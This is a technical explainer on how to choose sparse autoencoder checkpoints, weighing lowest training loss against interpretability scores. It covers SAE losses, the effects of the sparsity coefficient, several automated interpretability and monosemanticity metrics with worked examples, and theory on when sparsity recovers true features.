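# Choosing a sparse autoencoder checkpoint: lowest training loss or most interpretable features

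## Sparse autoencoders, their training loss and the choice of a checkpoint

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to study what the larger network represents. It takes in an activation vector, the list of numbers that one layer of the model produces for one token (a word or a piece of a word). It then outputs an approximate copy of that vector, built as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Researchers look at the texts in which each direction is active and try to interpret it.

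Training an SAE takes many thousands of steps, and the software can save the weights at any of them. Each saved version is a checkpoint. In machine learning, people usually choose the checkpoint with the lowest loss, which for an SAE means the best combination of reconstruction accuracy and sparsity. But people almost always train SAEs to get units that a person can understand, rather than for the reconstruction itself, and the checkpoint with the lowest loss may not have the most understandable units.

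### Why single neurons are hard to read

Many of a network's neurons are hard to interpret, even though they are the obvious units to read, because they are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. When this neuron fires, we can't tell from that alone which of the four was present.

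The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* that a space has only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions. A network with more features than that must therefore let their directions overlap. The overlap does little harm as long as each feature is rare, because two overlapping features then seldom occur together. The drawback is that each neuron takes part in many features.

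Superposition is probably not the only reason neurons are polysemantic. Bricken and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic also tried to train language models whose neurons fire one at a time, and the neurons were still polysemantic. They explain why with a small calculation for a single on-off neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts its own next token. If the neuron fires for one feature only, the model's prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If it fires for two, the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7, so training favours mixing two features in one neuron. The calculation concerns the language model's own loss, and Bricken and colleagues note that squared error, which SAEs use, need not favour mixing. They concluded that they should leave the language model as it is and decompose its activations afterwards.

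### Encoder, decoder and loss

Call the activation vector x. The encoder multiplies it by a matrix, adds a bias and sets every negative result to zero, an operation known as ReLU:

f(x) = ReLU(Wₑx + bₑ)

Each entry fᵢ(x) is the activation of one latent, and there are usually many more latents than entries in x. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on a layer of 512 neurons. The decoder then adds up the directions of the active latents, each scaled by its activation:

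x̂ = b_d + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Every latent has an encoder direction, which determines when it fires, and a decoder direction dᵢ, which it adds to the reconstruction. Neel Nanda (2023), in *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*, measured a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between the two, where 1 would mean identical directions. His explanation is that the best direction for detecting a feature has to avoid interference from neighbouring features, while the decoder direction only has to match the feature.

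Training adjusts all these weights to minimise the combined loss, averaged over many activation vectors:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The squared distance is the reconstruction error. The sum is the sparsity penalty, the L1 norm of the latents, and the sparsity coefficient λ sets its weight. Without the factor ‖dᵢ‖, the length of the decoder direction, training could avoid the penalty by shrinking every activation and lengthening every direction to compensate, leaving the reconstruction unchanged. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) uses this form, while Cunningham and colleagues prevent the same problem by fixing the length of every direction at 1.

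The effect of the coefficient λ is easiest to see with one latent. If the input is exactly a times the latent's unit direction and the latent fires with strength f, the loss is (a − f)² + λf. This is lowest at f = a − λ/2, or at f = 0 if a is below λ/2. The coefficient therefore sets a threshold for firing and also reduces the activation of any latent that does fire. Anthropic usually uses λ = 5, which puts the threshold at 2.5, on a scale where an activation vector with 512 entries has a typical length of about 22.6.

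L0, the average number of latents active on one input, measures sparsity more directly than the L1 norm does. But L0 is hard to minimise directly because a count changes in jumps and gives no gradient, so training minimises the L1 norm instead.

Some latents stop firing during training, and researchers call these dead. The three SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained on the language model Claude 3 Sonnet had roughly 1, 4 and 34 million latents, of which 2%, 35% and 65% never fired over a sample of ten million tokens. The larger SAEs still reached lower losses. A larger share of their latents were dead, but they also had more live ones, nearly 12 million in the largest, so an SAE can reach a low loss even when most of its latents are dead. Too large a λ makes the problem much worse, and Nanda's first few attempts failed because it left almost every latent dead.

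Newer designs drop the L1 penalty. A TopK SAE keeps the k most active latents on each input and sets the rest to zero. A BatchTopK SAE fixes the average number of active latents across a batch, so some inputs get more than others. Both let the designer set L0 directly, without λ. Their "combined loss" is the reconstruction error plus, in many implementations, a small auxiliary term to help revive dead latents. A JumpReLU SAE learns a firing threshold for each latent and keeps a coefficient, but uses it to weight a penalty closer to L0. SAELens' *Training Sparse Autoencoders*, the guide to a widely used open-source library, recommends BatchTopK and JumpReLU and labels the L1 design "legacy". Much of the evidence about training loss and interpretability comes from L1 SAEs.

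### Two rules for choosing a checkpoint

Minimum-loss selection computes the combined loss of every checkpoint from one training run, using the same activations and the same λ, and keeps the checkpoint with the lowest loss. The activations should preferably be held out from training. For a TopK or BatchTopK SAE, the rule compares reconstruction error at a fixed k.

Score-based selection keeps the checkpoint whose latents do best on a direct measure of interpretability, such as how well a written description of each latent predicts where it fires, instead of the checkpoint with the lowest loss. The rule also needs a minimum reconstruction quality, because an SAE with only ten perfectly clear latents would get an excellent average score but reconstruct almost none of the model's activations.

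Bricken and colleagues list three properties of a useful decomposition: people can interpret when each latent fires, they can interpret how it affects later layers, and the latents together explain a good part of what the layer does. The combined loss relates directly only to the third property, and it measures how well the SAE copies the layer's activations, not how well it explains what the layer does. A low loss can be linked to the other two properties only through sparsity.

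### When two losses are comparable

Within one run, at a fixed λ and on the same activations, a lower combined loss means a better solution to the same problem. The comparison also holds between SAEs of different sizes if they share λ, the data and the scaling of the data. It fails if λ differs. The penalty is never negative, so raising λ can only raise the loss for any given set of weights. The lowest achievable loss therefore rises with λ too, and picking the lowest loss across several values of λ would mean picking the smallest λ.

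Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a set of informal research notes, contains figures that show this. Each SAE below has 131,072 latents and takes its input from the MLP layer (the block of ordinary neurons) of a one-layer language model. The SAEs differ only in λ. The penalty term column is λ times the L1 norm. Loss recovered is the share of the language model's predictive performance that remains when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activations.

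| λ | L0 | L1 norm | Penalty term (λ × L1) | Normalised reconstruction error | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.6 | 17.2 | 34.5 | 0.031 | 98.3% |
| 5 | 38.7 | 11.6 | 58.0 | 0.066 | 96.4% |
| 10 | 20.1 | 7.1 | 71.2 | 0.131 | 91.4% |

Reconstruction error and the sparsity penalty both increase with λ, so choosing the lowest loss would mean picking the SAE with a hundred active latents per token, and an SAE with no sparsity penalty would have an even lower loss. Anthropic states that losses at different values of λ are not comparable, and that the team chose λ by looking for the most useful features. The team therefore relied on human judgement before comparing any losses.

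Values of λ do not carry over from one project to another. Anthropic uses 5, Nanda used 0.003, and Cunningham and colleagues used 0.00086 for one set of dictionaries. These differences come at least as much from how each project scales the activations, and whether it averages or sums the squared error, as from different preferences for sparsity.

Losses from different checkpoints of a single run may not be comparable either, because λ can change during training. Anthropic raises λ linearly from zero to its final value over the first 5% of steps, which is 10,000 steps in a default run of 200,000, so the objective changes at every step of that period. The loss logged under the current λ can rise while the SAE is getting better, and an early checkpoint may look good only because its loss included almost no sparsity penalty. Anyone with the saved weights can easily correct for this by recomputing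 every checkpoint's loss under the final λ.

Some newer recipes raise the sparsity coefficient throughout training. According to SAELens, Anthropic recommends this for JumpReLU SAEs. Every checkpoint before the last has then been trained under a weaker penalty than the final one. Recomputing the losses with the final coefficient makes them comparable, but almost inevitably favours later checkpoints, which were trained with coefficients closer to it. Earlier checkpoints also tend to have a higher L0, so choosing a checkpoint by interpretability score also means choosing a level of sparsity.

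Repairing dead latents causes smaller disturbances in the loss. Bricken and colleagues checked for dead latents at steps 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000 of a million-step run and pointed each one at an input that the SAE was reconstructing badly. The repairs eventually lowered the loss but also caused sudden, brief spikes, so a checkpoint saved just after a repair would look worse than checkpoints saved shortly before or after it.

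### Why the minimum usually falls at the end

Language-model activations are easy to produce in bulk, and most large SAEs are trained on each one only once. Bricken and colleagues used just over 8 billion activation vectors without repeating any, and they report that avoiding repetition matters for good results. Templeton and colleagues also made a single pass. An SAE trained this way has no small set of examples to memorise. Each new batch is held-out data when it arrives, so the training loss is a noisy estimate of the loss on unseen activations. That loss ordinarily keeps falling, quickly at first and then slowly. Nanda found that a related measure, loss recovered, kept improving throughout his run of 2 billion tokens.

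Learning-rate decay can add to the tendency for the loss to reach its minimum late in training. Anthropic's 2024 recipe and the sample configuration from SAELens both shrink the training steps to zero over the last 20% of the run. In neural-network training generally, this lowers the loss further because smaller steps let the weights settle. It is less clear whether SAEs benefit as much, since Bricken and colleagues tried it in 2023 and saw no gain. The case for a late minimum hardly depends on this benefit, though. The decay also makes the last few checkpoints nearly the same SAE, because the weights stop moving as the steps approach zero.

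Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest loss on a single-pass run therefore mostly means choosing the last one. Many users have no other checkpoint to choose from. The sample run in the SAELens guide, for example, sets the number of intermediate checkpoints to zero and saves only the finished SAE. An argument for selecting by interpretability score has to show that the SAE had better latents at some earlier point in the run, which these users don't save.

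Cunningham and colleagues trained some of their dictionaries for ten epochs, that is, ten passes over the same data. When a large SAE is trained repeatedly on a small dataset, its latents can start to fit the peculiarities of individual examples. The training loss then keeps falling while the loss on held-out data starts to rise. Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest loss will return one from before this rise if the loss is measured on held-out activations, but not if it is measured on the training data. Bricken and colleagues also list repeated epochs among the things that seem to affect how many latents die.

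### The loss as a stand-in for quality

It is sensible to rely on the loss because the training program computes it anyway and it needs no labels. Nobody has a list of the features that a language model represents, and Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a suite of tests for SAEs, say that researchers train on sparsity and reconstruction because they lack such labels. The suite's direct tests are designed to finish within one to two hours per SAE, which is tolerable for a finished SAE but adds up to a day or more for a run with twenty checkpoints.

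The loss can also stay nearly constant when sparsity changes a lot. Anthropic describes cases in which training for twice as long with half as many latents changed the reconstruction error and the L1 norm by less than 1% but cut L0 by 30%. The team took this as a reason to be careful with comparisons based on L0. It can also be a reason to be careful with comparisons based on the loss, since someone reading the SAE's output would notice 30% fewer active latents per token even though the combined loss barely changed.

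Anthropic's trust in the loss changed over time. In 2023 Bricken and colleagues wrote that they had looked for an equivalent of the test loss in ordinary machine learning but found nothing satisfactory. They tried a measure based on the total information in the SAE and its data, but it did not generally track sparsity or their own sense of how interpretable the features were. Instead, they inspected features by hand, checked how often latents fired, watched the reconstruction error, and tested on toy models with known features. The loss and apparent quality did sometimes improve together. Lower learning rates, given enough steps, brought both a lower loss and more latents that looked real, and so did repairing dead latents. The researchers judged which latents looked real by how often they fired, having observed anecdotally that almost none of the extremely rare ones made sense.

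By the spring of 2024, Anthropic's researchers were using the combined loss as their main guide. They adopted a change to the training method if it consistently lowered the loss by at least 1%, or if it simplified the method at roughly equal loss. For Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues used the loss to set the learning rate and to decide how long to train their largest SAE. They called it "a useful proxy, conditioned on a reasonable choice of the L1 coefficient", and reported that dictionaries with a low loss at λ = 5 tended to have interpretable features. They also called it imperfect and had little confidence that it was the best objective. A month earlier, Anthropic had warned that the link between loss and usefulness might break down at sufficient scale. An SAE researcher outside the company regretted in *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* that there was still no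 gold standard for judging a dictionary.

These statements report working experience. Templeton and colleagues give no correlation between loss and interpretability, and they compared whole training runs with different sizes and settings. A proxy can reliably distinguish a botched run from a sound one and still be useless for ranking the last ten checkpoints of a sound run, where the losses differ by very little. The statements also concern the L1 design, and *Dictionary Learning Optimization Techniques*, by Conerly, Cunningham and colleagues, describes how Anthropic's recipe has since changed.

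Nanda's 2023 replication gave early evidence that an SAE can score well on reconstruction even when most of its latents are uninterpretable. His SAE had 16,384 latents and recovered 92% of the language model's performance, measured against deleting the layer's output. That baseline is generous, since replacing the activations with their average already scores 25%. About 60% of the latents fired on fewer than one token in ten thousand. He could not interpret these latents, and their encoder directions were nearly all the same. Removing all of them lowered the recovered performance by only one point, to 91%. Of the remaining latents, six of the first eight he looked at seemed interpretable.

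*SAEBench*, which Nanda wrote two years later with Karvonen and other colleagues, treats a good balance of sparsity and reconstruction as necessary but not sufficient. It gives the limiting case of an infinitely wide SAE with an L0 of 1, which could give every possible activation vector its own latent. This SAE would reconstruct activations perfectly and be as sparse as possible, but it would offer no meaningful insight into the model.

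## How interpretability and monosemanticity are scored

Choosing a checkpoint by its features requires a measure of interpretability that a program can compute. Researchers use about ten such measures, which can disagree because they test different things. Some use only the inputs on which a latent fires, while others switch latents off or change them and record the effect. Most also need examples of concepts chosen and labelled in advance, so they cover only the few latents that correspond to those concepts.

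### Automated interpretability

Automated interpretability replaces the human reader with a language model. Karvonen and colleagues apply it to 1,000 live latents per SAE, using 2 million tokens of text split into 128-token sequences. For each latent, GPT-4o mini first reads sequences on which the latent fires. Some are the sequences with the strongest activations, and the rest are sampled at random, with stronger activations more likely to be chosen. Markers show the tokens where the latent fired, and the model writes a short description of what they have in common.

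GPT-4o mini, acting as a judge, then gets the description and 14 unmarked sequences in shuffled order: ten random ones, two with the strongest activations, and two from a sample weighted by activation. It predicts which sequences activate the latent, and the latent's score is the share of correct predictions. A high score means the judge can use the description to tell text that activates the latent from random text.

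In an invented example, a latent fires on mentions of lighthouses, and its description reads "lighthouses and coastal beacons". The judge picks both of the strongest sequences and one of the two weighted ones. It misses the other, which mentions only "the keeper", and wrongly picks a random sequence about harbours. The judge is therefore right on three of the four firing sequences and nine of the ten random ones, so the score is 12/14, or 0.86.

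This is less impressive than it looks. If none of the ten random sequences activates the latent, a judge who answers "no" every time scores 10/14, or 0.71. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, measured an average of 0.84 on a public SAE for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and that is best read as 0.13 above the empty answer. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) builds this correction into its definition of how much an explanation e helps:

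P(e) = E[score of predictions made with e] − E[score of an uninformative prediction]

E is the average over held-out examples. The lighthouse latent would get 0.86 − 0.71, or about 0.14 before rounding.

The test can easily miss a second meaning. Suppose the latent also fires, more weakly, on texts about tax law. The strongest activations are all on texts about lighthouses, so the description will probably mention only lighthouses. If one of the two weighted test sequences is about tax, the judge gets it wrong and the latent scores 13/14, or 0.93, which is higher than the score of the purely lighthouse latent above. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* makes the general point that testing one description shows how well that description predicts, but does not count the concepts that the latent responds to.

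Missing instances are even harder to catch. For example, a latent might fire on mentions of every lighthouse except Eddystone, because a more specific latent fires there instead. The judge would wrongly predict that the first latent fires on a text about Eddystone, but only if one of the ten random sequences mentioned it. That is unlikely, so in practice the latent would get a perfect score.

### A monosemanticity score from labelled concepts

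Monosemanticity is easy to define when the features are known. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) activates each feature alone and divides a neuron's strongest response by the sum of its responses to all features. A neuron that responds with strength 3 to one feature and 1 to another scores 0.75, and a neuron that responds to only one feature scores 1. Scores for real language models can't rely on a known list of features.

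Härle, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity*, use labelled concepts. Their feature monosemanticity score (FMS) needs texts that contain a concept, such as toxic language, and texts that don't. They run both kinds through the SAE and train a decision tree, a classifier that splits the texts by one latent at a time. Three sets of accuracies come out of this:

- a₀, the accuracy of the best single latent, which is the tree's first split
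- a₁, the accuracy of the best single latent once the first one is removed
- c₁ to cₙ, the accuracies of deeper and deeper trees, which can combine more latents

The score combines them as follows:

FMS_local = 2 × (a₀ − a₁)

FMS_global = 1 − (1/n) Σᵢ (cᵢ − a₀)

FMS = a₀ × (FMS_local + FMS_global) / 2

The local part is high if no other latent can replace the best one. The factor of 2 scales it to a range of 0 to 1, since guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5. The global part is high if adding more latents doesn't help. A perfect score of 1 requires one latent that identifies the concept without error while every other latent is useless for it. In Härle and colleagues' published code, the tree grows one level at a time and stops early if it reaches 99.9% accuracy. With several concepts, the final score is the average of their scores.

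Härle and colleagues use a public SAE for the language model Llama 3 8B as a worked example. The best latent reaches an accuracy of 0.75. The local part is only 0.10, which implies that the next best latent reaches 0.70, almost the same accuracy. The global part is 0.79, because deeper trees improve on the single latent by 21 percentage points on average. They report an FMS of 0.34.

Unlike automated interpretability, FMS penalises a latent for missing instances of its concept. If a latent fires on 60% of the toxic texts and on none of the others, its accuracy on balanced data is 0.8 rather than 1, and the score falls. FMS can't detect a second meaning that is absent from the test data, so a latent that responds to both toxic language and Korean would look monosemantic on an English dataset. The score also depends on how finely the concept is defined, and Härle and colleagues acknowledge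 that a latent can be monosemantic under one definition and polysemantic under another.

The formula also gives some odd scores. If an SAE contains two perfect copies of a toxicity latent, removing one doesn't reduce accuracy, so the local part is 0 and the FMS is 0.5, even though each copy has only one meaning. An SAE with no information about the concept gets 0.25, because its accuracy stays at 0.5 and extra latents add nothing. An SAE that spreads the concept over many weak latents can score even lower. For example, if a₀ and a₁ are both 0.6 and the average gain from deeper trees is 0.3, the FMS is 0.21. A low FMS is therefore hard to interpret without a₀.

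### A monosemanticity score from similar images

*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach, Karthik et al., 2025) scores monosemanticity without labels, in SAEs trained on image models such as CLIP, which learns to match pictures with captions. Its MonoSemanticity score (MS) is based on the idea that a latent with one meaning should fire on images that resemble each other.

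The calculation starts with a large set of images that the SAE did not see in training. A separate image model, the encoder, turns each image into a vector, and sₙₘ is the cosine similarity between the vectors of images n and m. The latent's activations are rescaled so that the weakest is 0 and the strongest is 1. Multiplying the rescaled activations of two images gives the weight of that pair, rₙₘ. The score is the weighted average similarity over all pairs of different images:

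MS = Σ rₙₘ sₙₘ / Σ rₙₘ

In an example with invented numbers, a latent has rescaled activations of 1.0 and 0.8 on two koala images and 0.2 on an image of a ruler. The koalas have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.1 to the ruler. Multiplying the activations in each pair gives weights of 0.8 for the koala pair and 0.2 and 0.16 for the koala-ruler pairs, so the MS is 0.756/1.16, or 0.65. If the ruler's activation were 1.0, the MS would drop to 0.35.

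This version of the formula is the one to implement. The preprint of the same paper divides by the number of image pairs instead of the sum of the weights, which would push the score of any rarely firing latent towards zero, no matter how similar its images are.

Pach and colleagues compared the monosemanticity score (MS) with human judgement on 1,000 pairs of neurons. For each pair, three people saw the 16 most activating images of each neuron and chose the set whose images looked more similar and more focused on one thing. The majority agreed with MS in 82.8% of cases. Agreement was 100% when the two neurons' scores differed by more than 0.8, but only 56.6%, close to chance, when they differed by less than 0.1.

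MS is worse than FMS at detecting when a latent misses instances of a concept. A latent that fires only on close-up photographs of koalas will probably score higher on MS than one that fires on all kinds of koala photographs, because close-ups resemble each other more. If a latent fires on only two images, its MS is the similarity between them.

Conversely, MS can be too low for latents that represent broad concepts. Pach and colleagues trained a Matryoshka SAE on photographs of plants and animals. In this design, small groups of latents must reconstruct the activation on their own before larger groups add detail. The average MS rose from 0.06 in the first group to 0.24 in the last, where the most specialised latents are. A latent for "bird" may have a clear meaning, but its images vary more than those of a latent for one species, so its MS is lower.

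MS also depends heavily on the encoder. For the raw neurons of one CLIP layer, the average MS is 0.01 with the encoder DINOv2 and 0.48 with a smaller CLIP model. Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, attribute such differences to the encoders themselves. CLIP's vectors are concentrated in one part of the space, so two images have an average similarity of 0.52 regardless of what they show, compared with 0.07 for DINOv3. Scores from different encoders are therefore not comparable. To address this, *Lost or Hidden?* (2026) shuffles the vectors among the images and recomputes MS, which gives the score expected by chance.

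Filus and Pokuciński propose a score that needs no encoder, the Tversky Monosemanticity Score (TMS). For each image, they list the latents whose activation exceeds their training average. They then take pairs of images that activate the latent being scored and, for each pair, divide the number of latents active on both images by the number active on at least one. If each image activates ten latents and four are shared, the result is 4/16, or 0.25. The latent's TMS is the average over up to 1,000 such pairs.

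TMS is based on the assumption that a latent for bird wings fires alongside latents for beaks and feathers, while a polysemantic latent fires alongside a more varied set of latents. A latent's score therefore depends on the other latents in the SAE. If the SAE split "feathers" into several narrower latents, two bird images might share fewer active latents, and the wing latent's TMS would fall even though the wing latent had not changed.

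### How the two scores relate to reconstruction and sparsity

Pach and colleagues trained SAEs on the last layer of CLIP with different values of K, the average number of active latents. As K rose from 1 to 50, the share of variance that the SAE reconstructed (R²) rose from 31.3% to 74.9%, while the mean MS fell from 0.37 to 0.07. Selecting among these SAEs on either measure alone would therefore give the worst result on the other. Pach and colleagues chose K = 20, where R² is 66.8% and the mean MS is 0.16. Filus and Pokuciński also found that TopK SAEs with K = 10 had clearly higher TMS than those with larger K.

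Comparing widths is a fairer test of whether lower loss goes with better latents, because Pach and colleagues kept K at 20 at every width. The figures below are for Matryoshka SAEs on the same CLIP layer, with DINOv2 as the encoder.

| Number of latents, relative to the layer's size | R² | Mean MS |
|---|---|---|
| ×1 | 66.8% | 0.16 |
| ×2 | 71.6% | 0.20 |
| ×4 | 74.1% | 0.23 |
| ×8 | 76.0% | 0.22 |
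| ×16 | 77.6% | 0.19 |
| ×64 | 78.2% | 0.13 |

Reconstruction and mean MS both improve as the SAE's width increases to four times the layer's size. Beyond that, reconstruction keeps improving while mean MS falls, and the SAE with the lowest reconstruction error has the lowest mean MS of all six. Mean MS rises and falls similarly for BatchTopK SAEs without the nested groups. These SAEs reconstruct activations one to three points better than Matryoshka SAEs of the same width, but their mean MS is lower at every width except the largest, where it is equal.

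I would not read too much into the decline, though. The mean falls partly because a wide SAE adds many low-scoring latents, and Pach and colleagues note that the number of latents above any given MS still grows with width. The widest SAE would therefore be better for finding the clearest latents, and a medium one for reading latents at random. The widest SAE also had a slightly higher L0 in testing, 22.5 instead of 20.

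These results don't show how the scores change during training. Pach and colleagues trained every SAE for 100,000 steps and compared the finished SAEs. Härle and colleagues mainly compare ordinary SAEs with SAEs trained with concept labels, which they call guided SAEs. The guided SAEs have a much higher FMS, but their training objective includes an extra term for the labels, so the result isn't evidence about which checkpoint of an ordinary run to keep.

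In a run where L0 drifts, the results for K suggest that MS would favour the sparsest checkpoint.

### Finding a known concept in a few latents

Sparse probing tests whether a labelled concept can be read from one latent or a handful. Karvonen and colleagues use 35 yes-or-no tasks from five datasets, such as whether a biography describes a nurse or whether a text is in French. For each task, they average every latent's activation over each text's tokens and pick the k latents whose averages differ most between positive and negative examples. They train a linear classifier, called a probe, on those latents with 4,000 texts and test it on another 1,000. The score is the probe's accuracy, and a high score at k = 1 means single latents correspond to the chosen concepts.

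Chanin measured an accuracy of 0.72 at k = 1 on the public Gemma SAE. Karvonen and colleagues got 0.65 on the same layer by probing single entries of the model's activation vector. Chanin also tested sae-probes, a variant that uses 113 datasets instead of five, and found it the most reliable measure in the suite.

At k = 1, sparse probing is similar to a₀ in FMS, but it applies no penalty if a second latent predicts the concept equally well. Like FMS, it can't detect meanings that don't appear in the datasets. Averaging over tokens can also hide missing instances. For example, a latent for French that doesn't activate on a tenth of French words will still have a high average on a French text.

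The absorption score targets exactly this failure. Feature absorption, which sparsity encourages, happens when a general latent stops firing on inputs that a more specific latent covers. Karvonen and colleagues test for it with spelling, because every English word has a known first letter. The procedure has four steps:

1. For each letter, train a probe on the language model's own activations. Its direction, p, serves as the true direction of "starts with S", for example.
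2. Use sparse probing to find the main latent for the letter. Add a further latent if it raises the probe's F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, by more than 0.03, since the SAE may have split the letter between several latents.
3. Take test words on which the probe is right but the main latents supply less of the direction p than the activation contains.
4. Add up what the main latents contribute along p, and separately what other latents contribute.

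A latent's contribution is its activation times the overlap between its decoder direction and p. The score for one word is then:

absorption = other latents' contribution / (other latents' contribution + main latents' contribution)

Suppose the "starts with S" latent contributes 1 on the word "short" and a latent specific to "short" contributes 3. The absorption for that word is 3/(1 + 3), or 0.75. The SAE's absorption is the average over all test words that the probe classified correctly. Words that don't meet the condition in step 3 count as 0. Karvonen and colleagues report 1 minus this average, so higher values are better.

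The default settings count any other latent with a positive contribution along p as absorbing, however little its direction resembles p, so they probably count some ordinary overlap between directions as absorption. The score also covers only first letters, and an SAE could handle those well while absorbing more important concepts.

### Switching latents off and changing them

Spurious correlation removal (SCR) tests whether removing a few latents removes one concept and leaves another intact. Karvonen and colleagues train a classifier on biographies in which every professor is male and every nurse is female, so that it learns a mixture of profession and gender. Next they find the latents most closely tied to gender, set them to zero and test the classifier on a balanced set where profession and gender are unrelated. The score is the share of the possible improvement that this achieves:

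SCR = (A_abl − A_base) / (A_oracle − A_base)

A_base is the accuracy on profession before the latents are removed, A_abl is the accuracy afterwards, and A_oracle is the accuracy of a classifier trained on profession directly. With invented values of 0.60, 0.74 and 0.95, the SCR would be 0.14/0.35, or 0.40. A high value means a small set of latents holds most of the gender information and little of the profession information.

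Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) extends the idea to datasets without a built-in bias. Karvonen and colleagues train one probe for each of several classes, such as accountant, architect and dentist. They zero the latents most relevant to one class and measure how much accuracy every probe loses:

TPP = average loss for the targeted class − average loss for the other classes

If zeroing the dentist latents lowered the dentist probe's accuracy by 0.30 and the other probes' accuracy by 0.04 on average (again, invented numbers), that class would contribute 0.26. The formula in their paper has the opposite sign, which would make a good SAE's score negative, but the scores they report are positive.

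SCR and TPP scores both depend on how many latents the researcher removes. Karvonen and colleagues remove between 5 and 500 latents and focus on the results for 20. An autoencoder that spreads a concept over 200 latents would score badly at 20, even if each latent were easy to interpret. Chanin found SCR and TPP the least trustworthy measures in the suite.

Neither test directly penalises bad reconstruction. Before applying the probes, Karvonen and colleagues typically add the SAE's reconstruction error back to its output, so only removing latents changes the probes' input. A checkpoint can therefore have a high SCR or TPP score despite a high loss.

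RAVEL (Resolving Attribute–Value Entanglements in Language Models) changes latents instead of deleting them. It tests whether these changes can make the language model treat Paris as a city in Japan while still completing "People in Paris speak" with "French". Karvonen and colleagues encode the tokens "Paris" and "Tokyo" with the SAE and train a mask that selects which latent values to copy from Tokyo to Paris. The SAE decodes the altered latents, and the language model continues from the result. The cause score measures how often the intended attribute changes, and the isolation score measures how often the other attributes stay the same. The RAVEL score is the average of the two.

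RAVEL covers cities (country, continent and language) and Nobel laureates (country of birth, field and gender). A supervised method that also learns its own directions scores 0.87, while Chanin measured about 0.71 for the public Gemma SAE. The reconstruction error is not added back, so a poor reconstruction can directly lower the score. But a high score doesn't prove that the SAE has one latent per attribute. Karvonen and colleagues point out that changing a few important latents can change the model's answer even when the concept is spread over many latents.

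The last measure in the suite is unlearning. The test selects 10 or 20 latents that fire often on biology texts and rarely on Wikipedia, and forces them to negative values whenever they fire. The SAE does well if the model then fails questions about hazardous biology but keeps at least 99% of its accuracy on unrelated subjects.

### Firing, decoder direction or both

The measures fall into two groups according to which part of a latent they examine.

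| Measure | What it examines | Latents it covers | Needs concept labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated interpretability | When a latent fires | A sample of 1,000 live latents | No |
| FMS | When a latent fires | The best latents for each concept | Yes |
| MS | When a latent fires | All latents that fire | No |
| TMS | When a latent fires | All latents that fire | No |
| Sparse probing | When a latent fires | 1 to 5 per concept | Yes |
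| Absorption score | Both | Latents that contribute to a first letter | Yes |
| SCR and TPP | Both | 5 to 500 per concept | Yes |
| RAVEL | Both | Those that the mask selects | Yes |
| Unlearning | Both | 10 or 20 | Yes |

None of them examines the decoder direction alone. That is possible on synthetic data, where the researcher knows the true directions.

The scores in the first five rows depend only on the encoder, so they don't measure what the decoder has learned. Shuffling the decoder directions among the latents would ruin the reconstruction but leave all five scores unchanged, because every latent would still fire on the same inputs. Chanin built an SAE like this as a control. This is a second reason for score-based selection to require a minimum reconstruction quality.

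Among the measures that use the decoder, only RAVEL and unlearning test a latent's effects on later layers, which is the second of the three properties Bricken and colleagues wanted from a decomposition. SCR and TPP apply probes to the altered activations without running the rest of the language model, and the absorption score doesn't run it either.

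## Theory: which features the combined loss rewards

None of these measures is part of the training loss, and reconstruction error alone does not favour interpretable latents. An SAE with twice as many latents as the activation vector has entries can reconstruct every vector perfectly by using one latent for the positive values of each entry and another for the negative values. These latents are as hard to interpret as the original neurons. Rotating all the axes together gives a different set of latents that reconstructs just as well, and there are infinitely many such rotations.

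### Why sparsity favours readable directions

When two dictionaries (sets of decoder directions) reconstruct the input equally well, the sparsity penalty determines which has the lower loss. Suppose a network represents two features, A and B, as perpendicular directions of length 1, and only one of them is present at a time. If the dictionary contains A and B, one latent firing at strength 1 reconstructs the input A, and the L1 norm of the latent activations is 1. If the dictionary is rotated by 45 degrees, A lies halfway between two latents. Both must fire at 0.71 to reconstruct it, which brings the L1 norm to 1.41. The reconstruction is equally good but the penalty is 41% higher, so training pushes the dictionary back towards A and B.

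In general, when decoder directions have length 1, the L1 norm of the latent activations in a perfect reconstruction can't be smaller than the length of the activation vector, just as a route with several legs can't be shorter than the straight line. The two are equal only if every active latent's decoder direction points along the vector. The L1 penalty is therefore lowest when the dictionary has a direction for every common input. Those directions match the features' directions if features mostly occur alone, but not if they often occur together.

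Formal results on recovering features depend on similar conditions. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) study SAEs that use the same directions to encode and decode, and that rely on the activation function for sparsity instead of an L1 penalty. Assuming that features are independent and equally common, they prove that the true directions minimise the reconstruction error as features become so rare that almost no input contains more than one. The minimum is unique if the SAE has exactly as many latents as there are features, but nobody knows how many features a language model has. The identifiability theorem in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) covers an unknown number of features, but it requires nearly perpendicular directions and a limit on how many features can be present in one activation.

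When features are less rare, an SAE can have the right directions and still give the wrong activations. In an example from Cui and colleagues, two features point in opposite directions and are present at strengths 1.0 and 0.8. They mostly cancel, leaving an activation of 0.2 along the first direction. The SAE's latents are 0.2 and 0, and the reconstruction is perfect. A better SAE wouldn't help, because the activation vector no longer contains the original strengths.

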